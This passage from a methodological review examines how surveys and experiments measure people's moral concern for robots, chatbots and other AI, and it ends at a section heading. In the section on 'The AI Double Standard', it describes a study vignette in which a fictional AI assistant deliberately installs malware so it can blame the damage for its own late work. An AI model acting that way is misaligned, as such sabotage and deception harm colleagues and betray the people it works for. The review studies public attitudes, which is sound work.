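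Similarly worded items can also produce factors. The three liberty items are close to paraphrases, and so are two of the purity items. Suppose that items within each group of three correlate at .7, partly because they sound alike, and that items from different groups correlate at .5. A six-factor model will fit far better than a one-factor model, but the factors will correlate at about .5 / .7 = .71. People who favour freedom for robots would then mostly be the same people who favour fairness and care for them. Six factors are therefore compatible with one broad attitude measured by six groups of items.

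Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database gave the scale twelve points out of thirteen (92%) and agreed that its items capture the construct. A comparison with human infants, perhaps the clearest example of moral patients, suggests more doubt. Four of the eighteen items concern whether people should obey robots, admire their skills, free them from others' control or let them do as they like. A devoted parent would reject these ideas about an infant, so the items concern the standing of a competent adult rather than moral consideration. A respondent who cared about robots as she cares about infants would lose points on them.

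Some items have the opposite fault, because a person with no concern for robots could agree with them. A warehouse manager who regards robots as equipment might want staff to obey the robot that directs forklift traffic, and might admire its skills. He might also want a customer-service robot to take in only wholesome information, so that it doesn't repeat obscenities to customers. These answers would raise his patiency score even though he is thinking only about people. Answers given for such reasons should correlate weakly with answers to the other items in the same group, so the item loadings would help to show how often respondents answer like the manager. Banks and Bowman didn't report those loadings in full.

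Banks and Bowman could reply that the scale measures six kinds of consideration rather than one minimum standard, and that a researcher interested in protection can leave out the authority and liberty items. That is a fair defence of the separate scores, but a weaker defence of averaging all eighteen answers into one number.

A deeper problem for the view that machines need their own structure is that the six factors come from moral foundations theory. The theory is meant to describe morality in general, so it predicts the same six factors when people judge how to treat a dog, a stranger or a national flag. If the theory is right, concern for machines shares its structure with concern for everything else, and only the wording of the scale's items is specific to robots. Researchers could check this by giving the eighteen items to matched groups, with "robot" replaced by "dog" for one group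 and "person" for another, and testing for measurement invariance. Only a difference in the factors or loadings would support the claim that concern for machines is organised differently.

*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026) gives some reason to expect that moral foundations are the wrong place to look for such a difference. It studied how 201 participants reacted to the abuse of robots. How humanlike the robot seemed influenced whether people cared, and their moral foundations influenced how they reasoned about it. If that holds in general, the six foundations describe how people explain their concern for a robot better than they describe how much concern they have.

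### What the items leave out

Researchers who need a short measure often take one from work on animals or write a few general questions. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) used four statements adapted from a study of concern for animals by Bastian and colleagues (2012). Participants first read about robots that humans had made "indistinguishable from humans, both physically and mentally". Some read that people sent these robots to work in radioactive mines, where the damage killed them, and others read that the robots wore out naturally. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, whether it would be wrong to override the robot's autonomy, to harm it, to let it die, and to exploit it for personal gain. Cronbach's alpha for the four items was .89.

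*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) used a two-question measure meant to suit three very different kinds of machine. The questions were how wrong it would be for someone to harm the entity and how far it deserves to be treated with moral concern. Alpha was .88, which for two items implies a correlation of about .79 between them.

A comparison of these measures with the eighteen items shows how much depends on the person who writes the list.

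| Treatment | Perceived Moral Patiency Scale | *Anti Robot Speciesism* | *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harming the machine | No direct item | Yes | Yes |
| Destroying it or letting it perish | No | Yes | No |
| Exploiting it | No direct item | Yes | No |
| Overriding its choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Respect and equal treatment | Yes | No | No |
| Owning or selling it | No | No | No |
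| Moral concern, in those words | No | No | Yes |

The longest of the three scales has no item on hitting, damaging or scrapping a robot. Its closest items are about protectors, and the item that mentions violence is about violence in the media that a robot might encounter. This is odd, because kicking a robot is the standard example in the literature. Someone who strongly objects to kicking robots but thinks they need no respect, freedom or equality could score near the bottom. None of the three scales has an item on whether a person may own or sell a machine, although ownership is the ordinary legal relation between people and robots today and seems to be the first thing that full moral standing would call into question.

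All three also leave beliefs about machines' feelings out of their measures of concern. This is a strength, because the belief that a machine can suffer is mind perception, and a scale that mixed mind perception with concern could not show whether one leads to the other. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* measures beliefs about pain and pleasure with separate items for that reason.

Items specific to machines require respondents to make assumptions about a robot's mind. Agreeing that people should help a robot achieve its goals means assuming that it has goals, and an item about forcing a robot into decisions "against its will" assumes that it has a will. Respondents who think that no existing robot has either must reject the statement or answer as if the robot had one. Two people with the same opinions could choose differently and receive very different scores. The vignette in *Anti Robot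 Speciesism* avoids this problem by describing a robot with a human mind, but its four items then measure concern for an imaginary being. The two general questions assume nothing about the machine's mind, so people can answer them about any machine, including a vacuum cleaner.

### Chatbots without bodies

Researchers built both robot scales before or during the spread of chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they had social robots in mind. The stories behind the patiency scale were about Ray, who had a body in every version, and the notes in Banks and Bowman's paper refer readers to RoboThespian, a humanoid made by Engineered Arts. Since then, chatbots have become the artificial entities that most people know best.

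Yet none of the eighteen items in the patiency scale mentions a body. A researcher could replace "this robot" with "this chatbot" and every item would still make sense. Some would suit a chatbot better, because chatbots offer opinions and take in large amounts of text.

Changing "robot" to "chatbot" would still change what several answers mean. A robot's owner could easily neglect to talk with it, so the item about talking can distinguish people who value the robot's company from people who don't. But chatbots are made for talking, so even a user who regards one purely as a tool would agree that people should talk with it. The item on wholesome information would become a question about training data, which many people would answer with users in mind. The items may make grammatical sense for a chatbot but no longer reflect concern for it, so researchers would need to run a new factor analysis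 and new correlations with other measures before using the scores.

The best evidence that patiency carries over from one kind of machine to another is a reanalysis of the Ray stories. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies*, compared 36 forms of moral and immoral treatment across the three robots, which looked like a machine, a human and a spider, and found that the forms were largely the same for all three. This suggests that the kinds of wrong people imagine may not depend much on a robot's body. However, all three robots had the same human name, and every participant wrote to the same set of dimensions, which would itself make the stories alike. The comparison also can't show what people would write about a system that exists only as text, because all three robots had bodies.

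For such a system they might well think of other wrongs. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, discuss Replika, a companion chatbot whose maker changed its personality without consulting users, some of whom then suffered measurable harm to their mental health. The example is about harm to people, but it also raises the question of whether it wrongs a chatbot to rewrite its personality, delete its memory of a user or withdraw it from service. No item in the patiency scale covers these acts.

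In a paper about the moral standing of conversational AI, Pasandi and Pasandi twice describe the patiency scale as validated. They don't use the scale, and they base their own framework on philosophy, three novels and three documented cases. The scale was validated for social robots, but a reader could easily take the citation to mean that it was validated for chatbots. Pasandi and Pasandi also argue that a chatbot has a body of sorts, made up of its interface, its servers and the energy they consume. Whatever its philosophical merits, this argument doesn't make the scale valid for chatbots, because validity depends on what respondents picture when they answer.

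*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* avoids the problem by asking the same two general questions about every system, so scores for a chatbot and a robot are at least based on the same wording. But two questions that correlate at .79 can't provide the detail that builders of robot scales want. They can't show whether concern has one component, three or six, or whether a person who wants to protect a chatbot from abuse would also object to its deletion.

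## The view that concern depends on the particular system

Two general questions suit any machine, so researchers can ask them about both a vacuum cleaner and a chatbot and compare the answers. On the third view of moral concern scores, a person's concern depends on which machine she has in mind, so its supporters expect the answers to differ a lot.

The view has a mild version and a strong one. In the model used earlier for the general trait, b_j is how much people in general care about entity *j*, and c_pj is whatever is specific to person *p*'s attitude toward it. In the mild version, machines differ in b_j, so nearly everyone cares more about a robot puppy than about a robot vacuum cleaner. In the strong version, c_pj is also large, and the people who care most about the puppy are often not the people who care most about the vacuum cleaner.

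If only b_j differs between machines, a question about "robots" can still rank people correctly as long as they picture similar machines, but the percentage who express concern will depend on which machines those are. If c_pj is large, the ranking for one machine will be a poor guide to the ranking for another. Most of the evidence so far supports the mild version, in which only b_j differs.

### Fourteen systems side by side

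In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, 975 Americans rated a random half of 26 entities. The sample matched the US population on age, sex and ethnicity. Twelve of the entities were not AI and ranged from a rock and a plate to an ant, a chimpanzee and an adult human. The other fourteen were real AI systems:

- three chatbots: ChatGPT, the companion Replika and the mental-health helper Wysa
- the voice assistants Alexa and Siri
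- AgentGPT, a program that carries out tasks by itself, and the image generator DALL-E
- AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, and Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy
- four robots: the Roomba vacuum cleaner, the four-legged industrial robot Spot, the humanoid Sophia, and Jennie, a robot puppy sold for companionship
- Tesla's Full Self-Driving car

Participants saw each entity's name, an image and a two-sentence description. They then answered the two patiency questions on sliders from 0 to 100.

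Jennie had the highest average of the fourteen, 35.92, and the Roomba had the lowest, 18.41. Sophia came second, followed by Spot and the Tesla. ChatGPT, Replika and Wysa did not differ significantly from one another, and all three scored a little above Alexa, Siri and the two game-playing programs.

Whether a gap of 17.5 points is large depends on the purpose. It is only about a fifth of the difference between the scores of a rock (11.74) and an adult human (95.39), and every AI scored below an ant, the lowest-rated animal. Someone who only wants to know whether Americans place AI nearer to rocks or to cats can safely use the average for the whole category. But the gap is large enough to distort a comparison between two surveys. Suppose that 30% of respondents to one survey picture something like Jennie when they read "robot" and the rest picture something like a Roomba. Their average would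 be 23.7. If the proportions were reversed in a later survey, the average would be 30.7, and the public would appear to care more even though nobody's opinion of any machine had changed.

The researchers expected concern to follow perceived experience, the capacity to feel pain and pleasure. Across the fourteen AIs, their regression model gives

patiency = 17.17 + 0.20 × agency + 0.43 × experience

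with every variable on the 0–100 scale. A person who thinks a system has ten points more experience will therefore tend to give it about four more points of patiency, which is more than twice the effect of ten points of agency. Jennie also ranked first on experience (16.87) and the Roomba last (4.86).

But perceived experience accounts for only part of the gap between them. Their 12-point difference in experience, multiplied by 0.43, comes to about 5 points of patiency, under a third of the 17.5-point gap. Agency can't explain the rest, because participants rated Jennie lowest in agency of all fourteen systems. Perceived mind explained 48% of the variation in patiency ratings when the model included the rock, the animals and the humans, but only 18% among the AIs alone. Some of this drop is expected, since the AIs lie close together on every measure, but how much mind someone sees in a machine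 is still a rather weak guide to how much concern they have for it.

Having a body might explain the rest. The four systems that scored highest on patiency all have one, and Replika, which was among the top three on experience, fell behind Spot and the Tesla on patiency. But the Roomba also has a body, and it wasn't among the top four. Price could matter too, since wrecking a Tesla costs its owner a lot of money. After a further analysis, the researchers think harm to owners is unlikely to explain their results, though they concede that two questions can't fully separate concern for a machine from concern for people connected to it.

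### Which features matter: a conjoint experiment

Jennie differs from a Roomba in appearance, purpose, sound and much else, so researchers can't tell from ratings of whole products which of these differences matters. For this kind of problem they use conjoint experiments, a method that comes mainly from marketing. Participants repeatedly choose between descriptions of two products. The products' features vary at random, so researchers can estimate the effect of each feature separately.

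Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) applied the method to moral consideration in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, with 1,163 American participants. An earlier version, *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, has the same number of participants and the same 30,238 descriptions of artificial beings. The two papers therefore report one experiment and are not independent evidence. The figures below come from the final version.

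The researchers selected eleven features. Seven were already common in the literature, and four came from a pretest in which people rated how much 24 features mattered. They worded the features as behaviour, such as "expresses emotions" instead of "feels emotions", so that participants who think machines can't have feelings could still answer. Each participant saw seven of the eleven features, which stayed the same across thirteen rounds. In each round, the participant read about two artificial beings side by side and chose the one that it would be "more morally wrong for you to harm".

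The main result for each feature is its average marginal component effect. This is the difference, in percentage points, between how often participants chose beings with the feature at a given level and how often they chose beings with it at the baseline level, averaged over the random combinations of other features. For most features the baseline was "not at all", and for the body it was "no physical body".

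| Feature | "Somewhat" | "To a great extent" |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves on moral judgments | 11.3 | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 10.1 | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| Body | 6.6 (robot-like) | 15.9 (human-like) |
| Tries to avoid damage | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Behaves autonomously | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 5.5 | 9.1 |
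| Uses intelligence | baseline | 8.4 |

The eleventh feature was purpose. Participants were 11.5 points less likely to choose beings made for entertainment, 9.9 points less likely to choose those that worked for a business, and 8.2 points less likely to choose the subjects of scientific experiments than to choose beings made for social companionship.

Participants chose one being in each pair, so the overall rate of choice was 50%. The 23.7-point effect of moral judgment means that they chose beings with no moral judgment about 38% of the time, beings with some about 50%, and beings with a great deal about 62%. These rates include pairs in which both beings had the same level. If the effect grows evenly from level to level, participants would choose a being with a great deal of moral judgment over one with none about 70% of the time. For program complexity, which had the smallest effect of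 the features measured on the same three levels, the figure would be about 58%.

The margins of error are around two points either way, so moral judgment and emotion expression are too close to separate, as are emotion recognition, cooperation and a human-like body. Ladak and colleagues put the first two features in a top tier, the other three in a middle tier, and damage avoidance, language, autonomy, purpose and complexity in a bottom tier. They left intelligence out of the ranking because it had only two levels. Some differences between features were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the exact order within the lower half matters little.

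The abstract of the final paper lists human-like bodies first among the largest effects, but four other features had larger effects in the paper's results. The abstract of the earlier version gives the correct order.

The researchers also explain the same numbers differently in the two versions. In the earlier one, they concluded that people give machines more consideration the more human the machines seem in mind, looks and behaviour. In the final one, they stress that four of the top five features concern behaving well towards people, and they suggest that people see AI as a threat and give it consideration on condition that it shows good intentions. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure perceived threat. Pauketat and Anthis measured it two years earlier and found that perceived threats to jobs, resources and human identity predicted moral consideration less well than they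 had expected.

The results fit less well with theories that tie concern to perceived feeling alone. Emotion expression ranked near the top, as these theories predict, but trying to avoid damage, which should suggest a capacity for pain, ranked in the bottom tier. The results fit even less well with moral typecasting theory, which holds that people see an entity as either a moral agent or a moral patient. The theory predicts less concern for a machine that acts on moral judgments, but such a machine received more.

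For the question of whether concern depends on the particular system, the design has a limit that is easy to miss. When a participant compares beings *j* and *k*, the choice depends on the difference between two ratings by the same person:

y_pj − y_pk = (b_j − b_k) + (c_pj − c_pk)

The person's general generosity, a_p, has dropped out. A participant who cares about every machine and one who cares about none must each choose one being per round, and they could make identical choices. So the experiment can't be evidence against a general trait, however large the effects it finds. It also can't show how many people think harming either being would be wrong at all. The researchers asked about that separately, and used the answers only to check that the main results held.

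Averages also don't show whether the strong version of the view is true. An effect of 23.7 points could arise because everyone gives moderate weight to moral judgment, or because a minority decides on that feature alone while the rest ignore it. People would disagree substantially about which machines deserve concern only in the second case.

A final difficulty is that results for invented beings may not carry over to real ones. The highest-rated real system in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* was Jennie, a robot puppy, but the experiment with invented beings did not include an animal-like body, as Ladak and colleagues acknowledge. Its table of effects alone would have given little reason to expect Jennie to come first. Deletion and kicking are also different harms, and some participants may have judged the act rather than the being. The researchers checked this with twenty new people,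 who mostly took "harm" to cover any damage, physical or psychological, and explained their choices by what the beings were like. That is reassuring, but twenty people is a very small sample.

### The reply that AI is a social group

Defenders of general questions reply that people respond to individual foreigners but also have attitudes towards foreigners as a group, and that surveys about immigrants are useful even though immigrants differ. Pauketat and Anthis make this argument for machines in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, where they deliberately asked about "robots/AI" as a group. They point out that researchers who study reactions to a single robot usually assume, without testing, that those reactions extend to all similar robots. They also think that attitudes to the whole group could inform laws that cover all AI, much as "human rights" and "animal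 welfare" cover many different individuals.

The idea that people treat machines as a group draws on social identity theory, which psychologists developed in the 1970s to explain how people think and behave as members of groups. *Social Identity in Human-Agent Interaction* (Seaborn, 2025) introduces the theory to researchers who study how people interact with machines. *Human–robot interaction through the lens of social psychological theories of intergroup behavior* (Smith, Šabanović and Fraune, 2021) applies the same body of research to robots. It argues that because robots differ from humans, people regard them as members of an outgroup that may compete with their own group. If so, people can have a real attitude toward robots in general even though the machines vary, just as they can be prejudiced against an outgroup whose members vary.

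Smith and colleagues have had mixed results when testing this theory. They review ten published studies with 1,635 participants in total and, to their credit, also report twelve unpublished studies with 1,692 participants that gave null or inconsistent results, which many research teams would not report. More than half of the studies, with more than half of the participants, gave the theory no clear support.

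Some of Pauketat and Anthis's results fit the group view better. One of the strongest predictors of people's moral consideration of AI was substratism, their term for prejudice against AIs because they are made of silicon and not living tissue. Because this prejudice applies to AIs as a category, a person who holds it can be expected to show less concern for chatbots and robot puppies alike. The 2025 ratings are also compatible with such an attitude, since the fourteen systems largely clustered together on patiency, above the inanimate objects and well below the animals. People seem to have both a view of AI in general and opinions about particular machines.

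Pauketat and Anthis concede that their approach gives up specificity, and that people respond differently to different AIs. Their comparison with animal welfare supports this point, perhaps more than they intended, because animal welfare laws usually protect some species and leave others out. A legislature that considered protecting machines would probably do the same, and would need to know whether voters had a companion robot or a warehouse arm in mind. Asking about AIs as a group makes sense when the decision concerns the whole group, such as a vote on whether any AI could ever have legal rights. It is much less helpful to a company that wants to know how people will react when it retires one chatbot.

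### From one assistant to all of them

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) report two experiments that test whether opinions of one machine carry over to others. In each, participants read a short story about a human or AI assistant at a workplace with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software so that it can blame the damage for its own late work, and colleagues get into trouble as a result. In the other, it follows standard procedure to install the software it needs, and nothing goes wrong. Participants then rated both the assistant and a wider group from 1 to 7 on six items adapted from the AIMS survey, such as whether they deserve to be treated with respect.

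In the first experiment, 720 participants answered questions about the group of similar assistants. In the second, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 participants answered questions about AIs in general and humans in general.

| Group rated | After the harmful act | After the neutral act | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 3.45 | 3.82 | 0.37 |
| Human assistants | 5.53 | 5.89 | 0.36 |
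| AIs in general | 3.65 | 4.28 | 0.63 |
| Humans in general | 6.34 | 6.59 | 0.25 |

One fictional assistant's sabotage lowered the moral consideration that people gave to all chatbot assistants and, in the second experiment, to AIs as a whole. The second result is more striking because the group was broader and the assistant had a name that set it apart. The sabotage lowered the rating of the assistant, Ezal the AI, by 1.25 points, from 4.89 to 3.64, and the rating of AIs in general by 0.63, about half as much. Based on the published standard errors, the drop for AIs in general is roughly 0.45 of a standard deviation, a moderate effect for a story that takes a minute or two to read.

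Manoli and colleagues describe a double standard, because they found no significant drop for humans in general (p = .47). They suggest that people see AIs as an outgroup whose members are much alike, and see humans as varied. The contrast is real but probably less sharp than they claim. The standard errors for humans are 0.05 each, which would make a gap of 0.25 about three and a half times its own standard error. Taken at face value, humans lost some standing too, though the data do support the conclusion that AIs lost significantly more.

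In the first experiment, the gap of 0.37 for chatbot assistants is about 2.4 times its standard error, which is decent evidence but weaker than the reported p-value of less than .001 implies. For the individual chatbot, the printed averages show the opposite pattern from the one the text describes, so the group averages are the better guide.

These experiments count against both extremes. Participants' respect for AIs in general depended partly on what Ezal did, which suggests that concern doesn't attach only to particular systems. Their attitudes to AI as a group also moved a long way after one story, which suggests those attitudes weren't settled. A survey about "AIs" may therefore partly reflect attitudes to whatever AI the respondents last read about. Manoli and colleagues measured the effect straight away, so how long it lasts is unknown. Participants also answered nearly identical items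 about the assistant and the group within minutes of each other, which may have encouraged consistent answers.

The results also fit the conjoint experiment, in which moral judgment was the feature that most increased how wrong people thought it was to harm an artificial being. Here, immoral conduct lowered the respect that people thought an AI deserved. Apparently people's concern for machines depends a good deal on how the machines behave towards people, whereas their concern for infants or dolphins hardly depends on such behavior.

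A good experience with one robot can also improve attitudes towards others. In 2026 Junko Kanero reported on a procedure in which a person and a humanoid robot take turns disclosing things about themselves, modelled on exercises that help strangers become friends. Among 103 university students, it improved attitudes towards social robots in general, partly by increasing trust, sympathy and respect. She measured attitudes, not moral concern specifically, and the students had met a robot in person. Even so, her study and the stories about Ezal suggest that one encounter can shift opinions of the whole category in either direction.

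### Labels, descriptions and product names

The simplest way to test whether the target matters is to change one word in a question. According to Ladak and colleagues, Lima and colleagues (2020) compared "robots" with "AIs" and found no difference in the rights that respondents would grant them. Lima and colleagues also found that describing the machines as "fully autonomous" raised support for their rights. This suggests that a change of name matters less than a change in what the machine can do. However, the comparison of names covers only two broad terms and one outcome, so it doesn't show that "algorithm", "chatbot" or "companion" could be substituted without changing the responses.

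Adding "sentient" has a much larger effect, as the AIMS answers about respect suggested. Pauketat and Anthis's respondents also attributed more emotional capacity to future AIs than to present ones. "Sentient" and "future" both give information about the machine's mind, so adding them is more like adding "fully autonomous" than like replacing "robot" with "AI".

A robot's purpose can also affect people's concern for it. Wang and Krumhuber (2018) described robots as built either for social support or for profit. People thought the social robots had more emotional capacity, and gave valuable ones more protection from electric shocks. Merely mentioning what robots are for in a survey question could therefore change people's answers.

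People's concern differs clearly between finer categories of AI. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) had AIMS respondents rate their moral concern for eleven types of AI. Digital copies of human brains and human-like robots received the most, followed by digital copies of animal brains and animal-like robots, and characters in video games received the least. A copied brain has no body, so physical presence can't be the only thing that attracts concern. The order of types also doesn't predict the order of products. Animal-like robots ranked below human-like ones in AIMS, but when people rated actual machines, Jennie the puppy had a higher average than Sophia the humanoid.

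Something similar may have happened between Manoli and colleagues' two experiments. After the neutral story, "chatbot assistants" averaged 3.82 and "AIs, in general" averaged 4.28. People may have less regard for the assistants they know than for AI in general, which can include AIs from films and novels. The comparison is weak evidence, because the experiments had different participants and asked different sets of questions.

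A name alone can suggest what a system is like. Before choosing "Ezal", Manoli and colleagues tested possible names on 124 people. Some, such as "Jordan", seemed strongly human and others, such as "XZ103", strongly artificial, so they picked one that fell in the middle on human-likeness, consciousness and pleasantness. A product called Claude or Siri may therefore start with an advantage over one called ChatGPT, whatever the systems can do. The 2025 ratings cannot be used to check this, because they cover only one general-purpose chatbot. The researchers left out Claude and Gemini because both serve much the same purpose as ChatGPT. That was a sensible way to save participants' time, but it assumes that products with the same purpose attract the same concern, and the main reason to name products is to test that assumption.

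Respondents also may not be judging the product itself, even when its name is familiar. Many participants knew little about several of the fourteen systems, and must have relied on the two sentences and the picture. Jacobs and colleagues found that people attributed more agency and experience even to ChatGPT after seeing three short prompts with its answers. If three exchanges can do that, someone who has never used a chatbot and someone who uses one daily are hardly rating the same thing.

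Companion apps show this most clearly. The 2025 study gave participants a short description of Replika with an image, and they scored it about the same as ChatGPT. Ladak and colleagues cite research on Replika users, some of whom felt guilty about causing its "death" by deleting the app, or about giving it too little emotional support. These users chose to have a companion, so they may have cared more to begin with. But an average over the general public, most of whom have never opened the app, hides a small group with strong attachments.

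### A general score and a named system, in the same people

The most direct test of how far concern depends on the system would be to have people complete a general scale and rate a named product such as ChatGPT, then correlate the two. None of the studies above did both. Participants in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* rated named systems but completed no general scale. Ladak and colleagues' participants chose between invented beings, and Manoli and colleagues' participants read about invented assistants. Pauketat and Anthis used a version of the Moral Expansiveness Scale but asked about robots and AI as a group. Any claim that a high general score means more concern for ChatGPT is therefore still an inference.

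Researchers could come close to an answer using only the existing 2025 data. Each participant rated about seven AI systems and six other entities, such as a cat, a crab, a river and a plate, on the same two questions. Averaging each person's ratings of the non-AI entities, after adjusting for which ones that person saw, would give a rough general score. About 490 people rated each AI system, so a correlation between this score and concern for ChatGPT would be accurate to within about .08 either way.

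The researcher would have to account for people who push every slider to the right, since that habit alone would make the two sets of ratings correlate. Their ratings of the plate and the rock would help identify them, because few people sincerely think a plate deserves much moral concern.

A correlation of around .5 for every system would mean that ChatGPT, Jennie and the Roomba behave like ordinary items on a general scale and differ mostly in b_j. If the correlation were strong for Jennie, the robot puppy, but close to zero for ChatGPT, concern for Jennie would look like an extension of concern for animals, and scores on the general scales would barely predict who cares about chatbots.

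## Whether the answer format changes who is included

Researchers can ask people to circle entities on a list, cross them out, sort them into four circles, click on one of sixteen nested circles, divide a budget of concern among entities, rank them, or rate each one on a slider. They describe the results of most of these tasks as a person's moral circle. But a person whose opinion of robots stays the same can be counted as including them on one task and excluding them on another.

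### Circling and crossing out

In the simplest task, researchers give people a list of entities and tell them either to circle those that deserve moral consideration or to cross out those that don't. In three studies, Laham found that participants who decided which entities to exclude ended up with larger moral circles than those who decided which to include. Anyone with a firm view of every entity would have ended up with the same circle either way. The exclusion group then also rated various outgroups as more worthy of moral treatment. Circle size statistically accounted for this effect, but that evidence is weaker because Laham assigned the instructions and not the circle sizes.

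Doubt would explain the gap if people circle an entity only when they are fairly sure it belongs, and cross it out only when they are fairly sure it doesn't. They would then leave an entity they are unsure about unmarked, which excludes it in the circling task and includes it in the crossing-out task. Entities they are sure about, such as family members, would come out the same on both tasks.

Many people are probably unsure whether robots deserve moral concern. Suppose that 20% of respondents are sure that robots belong, 40% are sure that they don't, and 40% can't decide. Then 20% would include robots if asked to circle the entities that belong, but 60% would if asked to cross out those that don't. Laham's list had no artificial entities, so we can only guess how large the gap is for machines. It would be small if most people were sure that robots don't count. But one short story about a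 saboteur called Ezal noticeably lowered people's regard for AIs in general, which suggests that many people are not sure.

*How we decide who and what we care about* (Medical Xpress, 2018), a popular article that also considers whether robots might gain moral standing, lists the switch between choosing what to include and choosing what to exclude among influences "beyond our conscious awareness". If that is right, respondents can't correct for it themselves.

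### What respondents compare just before they answer

Crimston and colleagues cite Laham's experiments, which compared circling with crossing out, together with a later set on animals, which did not. In the later set, Bastian, Costello and colleagues (2012), in *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern*, had everyone do the same kind of task, marking the animals on a list that they felt "morally obligated to show concern for". They varied what participants thought about beforehand, with some comparing animals to humans and others comparing humans to animals.

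| Study | Animals compared to humans | Humans compared to animals | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 Australian students, who chose their own framing in an essay | 20.44 animals | 14.06 | |
| 49 students in Australia, who read one of two editorials | 15.00 | 10.08 | |
| 109 Canadian students, who wrote on an assigned question | 14.60 | 10.71 | 10.86 |

The essay study shows only an association, since students who already cared about animals may have been more likely to write that animals resemble humans. The editorial study is an experiment, but its result appears to depend on excluding two students. Bastian and colleagues dropped them from the group that read about humans being like animals because each had circled more than 23 animals. If the two had been kept, the gap would have shrunk to fewer than four animals and, by a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, would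 no longer have been significant.

The Canadian experiment is the most convincing. The researchers randomly assigned students to write about how animals are similar to humans, how humans are similar to animals, or how telephones are similar to computers. Only writing about how animals are similar to humans enlarged the moral circle. Students who wrote about how humans are similar to animals marked about as many animals as those who wrote about telephones.

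Bastian and colleagues explain this with a model of similarity that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1977. In symbols, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

s(a, b) = θ f(shared features) − α f(features only *a* has) − β f(features only *b* has), with α > β

Here *a* is the thing that people compare and *b* is the standard they compare it to. People know far more about humans than about animals, so they can think of many features that only humans have. These features count more when humans are *a* than when humans are *b*. Animals therefore seem more like humans than humans seem like animals.

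A questionnaire that has people rate how humanlike a robot is, just before they answer moral questions about it, invites the kind of comparison that enlarged the moral circle for animals. But in the essay and editorial studies, the enlargement went together with a belief that farm animals can sense and feel, while ratings of the animals' intellect did not differ significantly between the groups. People credit existing machines with very little feeling, so comparing robots with humans might instead draw attention to their thinking, and the effect on moral concern might then be small.

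### In or out, or by degrees

Circling and crossing out both force a yes-or-no answer. The Moral Expansiveness Scale avoids this by using four graded circles, but anyone who wants to report what share of people "include" robots must decide which circles count. Suppose that 10% of respondents place robots in the inner circle, 15% in the outer circle, 35% on the fringes and 40% outside. The share who include robots is then 60%, 25% or 10%, depending on the cutoff.

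A study of children shows that the cutoff can change a finding as well as a percentage. *The developmental origins of moral concern* tested 151 children aged four to ten, one at a time. The experimenter showed each child 24 pictures in random order, asked how much the child cared about each one, and had the child place it on a mat with three circles. The inner circle was for things the child really cared about, the middle one for things the child cared about a little, and the outer one for things the child didn't care about at all. The experimenter left out any picture the child couldn't identify, and checked every six pictures that the child remembered what the circles meant.

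When the researchers analysed all three levels, older children showed no more concern overall than younger ones (p = .768). When they merged "a little" and "a lot" into a single category, older children were clearly more inclusive (p < .001). The estimated odds that a child cared at least a little about a given entity rose by about a quarter with each year of age. Younger children had used the middle circle less and the two extremes more, and in the three-level analysis their extra placements at the extremes cancelled out. The same placements can therefore support the claim that moral circles grow during childhood or contradict it, depending on whether the two levels are merged. The researchers ran the merged analysis only after seeing the data, which is a reason for some caution about the growth.

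Pictures could help with machines because everyone would judge the same robot. But answers would then depend on which robot the researcher drew, and a friendly face might affect them more than any item wording. The children's task had a category for objects but none for machines. Its wording would also cause trouble, since a child may care a great deal about a toy robot because it is hers, without thinking that anything done to it could be wrong for the robot's own sake.

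### Sixteen nested circles

*Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) used a much longer series of circles, each containing all the ones before it.

| Step | What the step adds |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Immediate family; extended family; closest friends; more distant friends |
| 5–6 | Acquaintances; everyone you have ever met |
| 7–9 | People in your country; on your continent; on every continent |
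| 10–12 | Mammals; other vertebrates; all other animals on earth, down to amoebae |
| 13 | Animals elsewhere in the universe, including aliens |
| 14 | All other living things, including plants |
| 15 | All other natural things, including rocks |
| 16 | Everything else that exists |

In one version of the task, 131 Americans clicked on the step that best represented the extent of their moral circle. This version suits large international surveys because it takes only one click. Liberals tended to click further out than conservatives. Waytz and colleagues present this result as maps of the clicks and describe it as qualitative.

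None of the sixteen steps mentions machines. A robot is neither alive nor natural in the ordinary sense, so it is included only at step 16, after amoebae and rocks. No step fits a woman who cares about her family, her dog and a companion robot. The step for mammals leaves out the robot, and step 16 also includes things like gravel. Someone who chooses step 16 because he thinks all of creation is sacred is counted as including robots, though he may not have thought of them. Other respondents might regard a sentient AI as a living thing and feel that step 14 covers it. A researcher who sees only the step number can't tell these people apart.

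Psychologists call a set of questions like this a cumulative or Guttman scale, after Louis Guttman, who formalised the idea in the 1940s. Anyone who accepts step 12 is supposed to accept steps 1 to 11 as well, so a single number should give the whole pattern of answers. If people could include or exclude each of the sixteen additions separately, there would be 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible moral circles, but one click can express only sixteen of them.

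This loss matters because concern doesn't fade in the same order for nearly everyone. Step 9 of the nested item includes people on every continent, and so includes murderers, yet villains scored below rose bushes on the Moral Expansiveness Scale. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* reports that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, expressed less concern for friends and family than ordinary respondents did, and more for strangers, villains and animals. The nested item would place them further out and miss their lower concern for friends and family.

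The nested item's order also seems wrong for machines. It includes robots only after rocks, but the patiency ratings in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* put every AI system between a rock and an ant, which suggests a place somewhere between steps 12 and 15.

### Dividing a budget of concern

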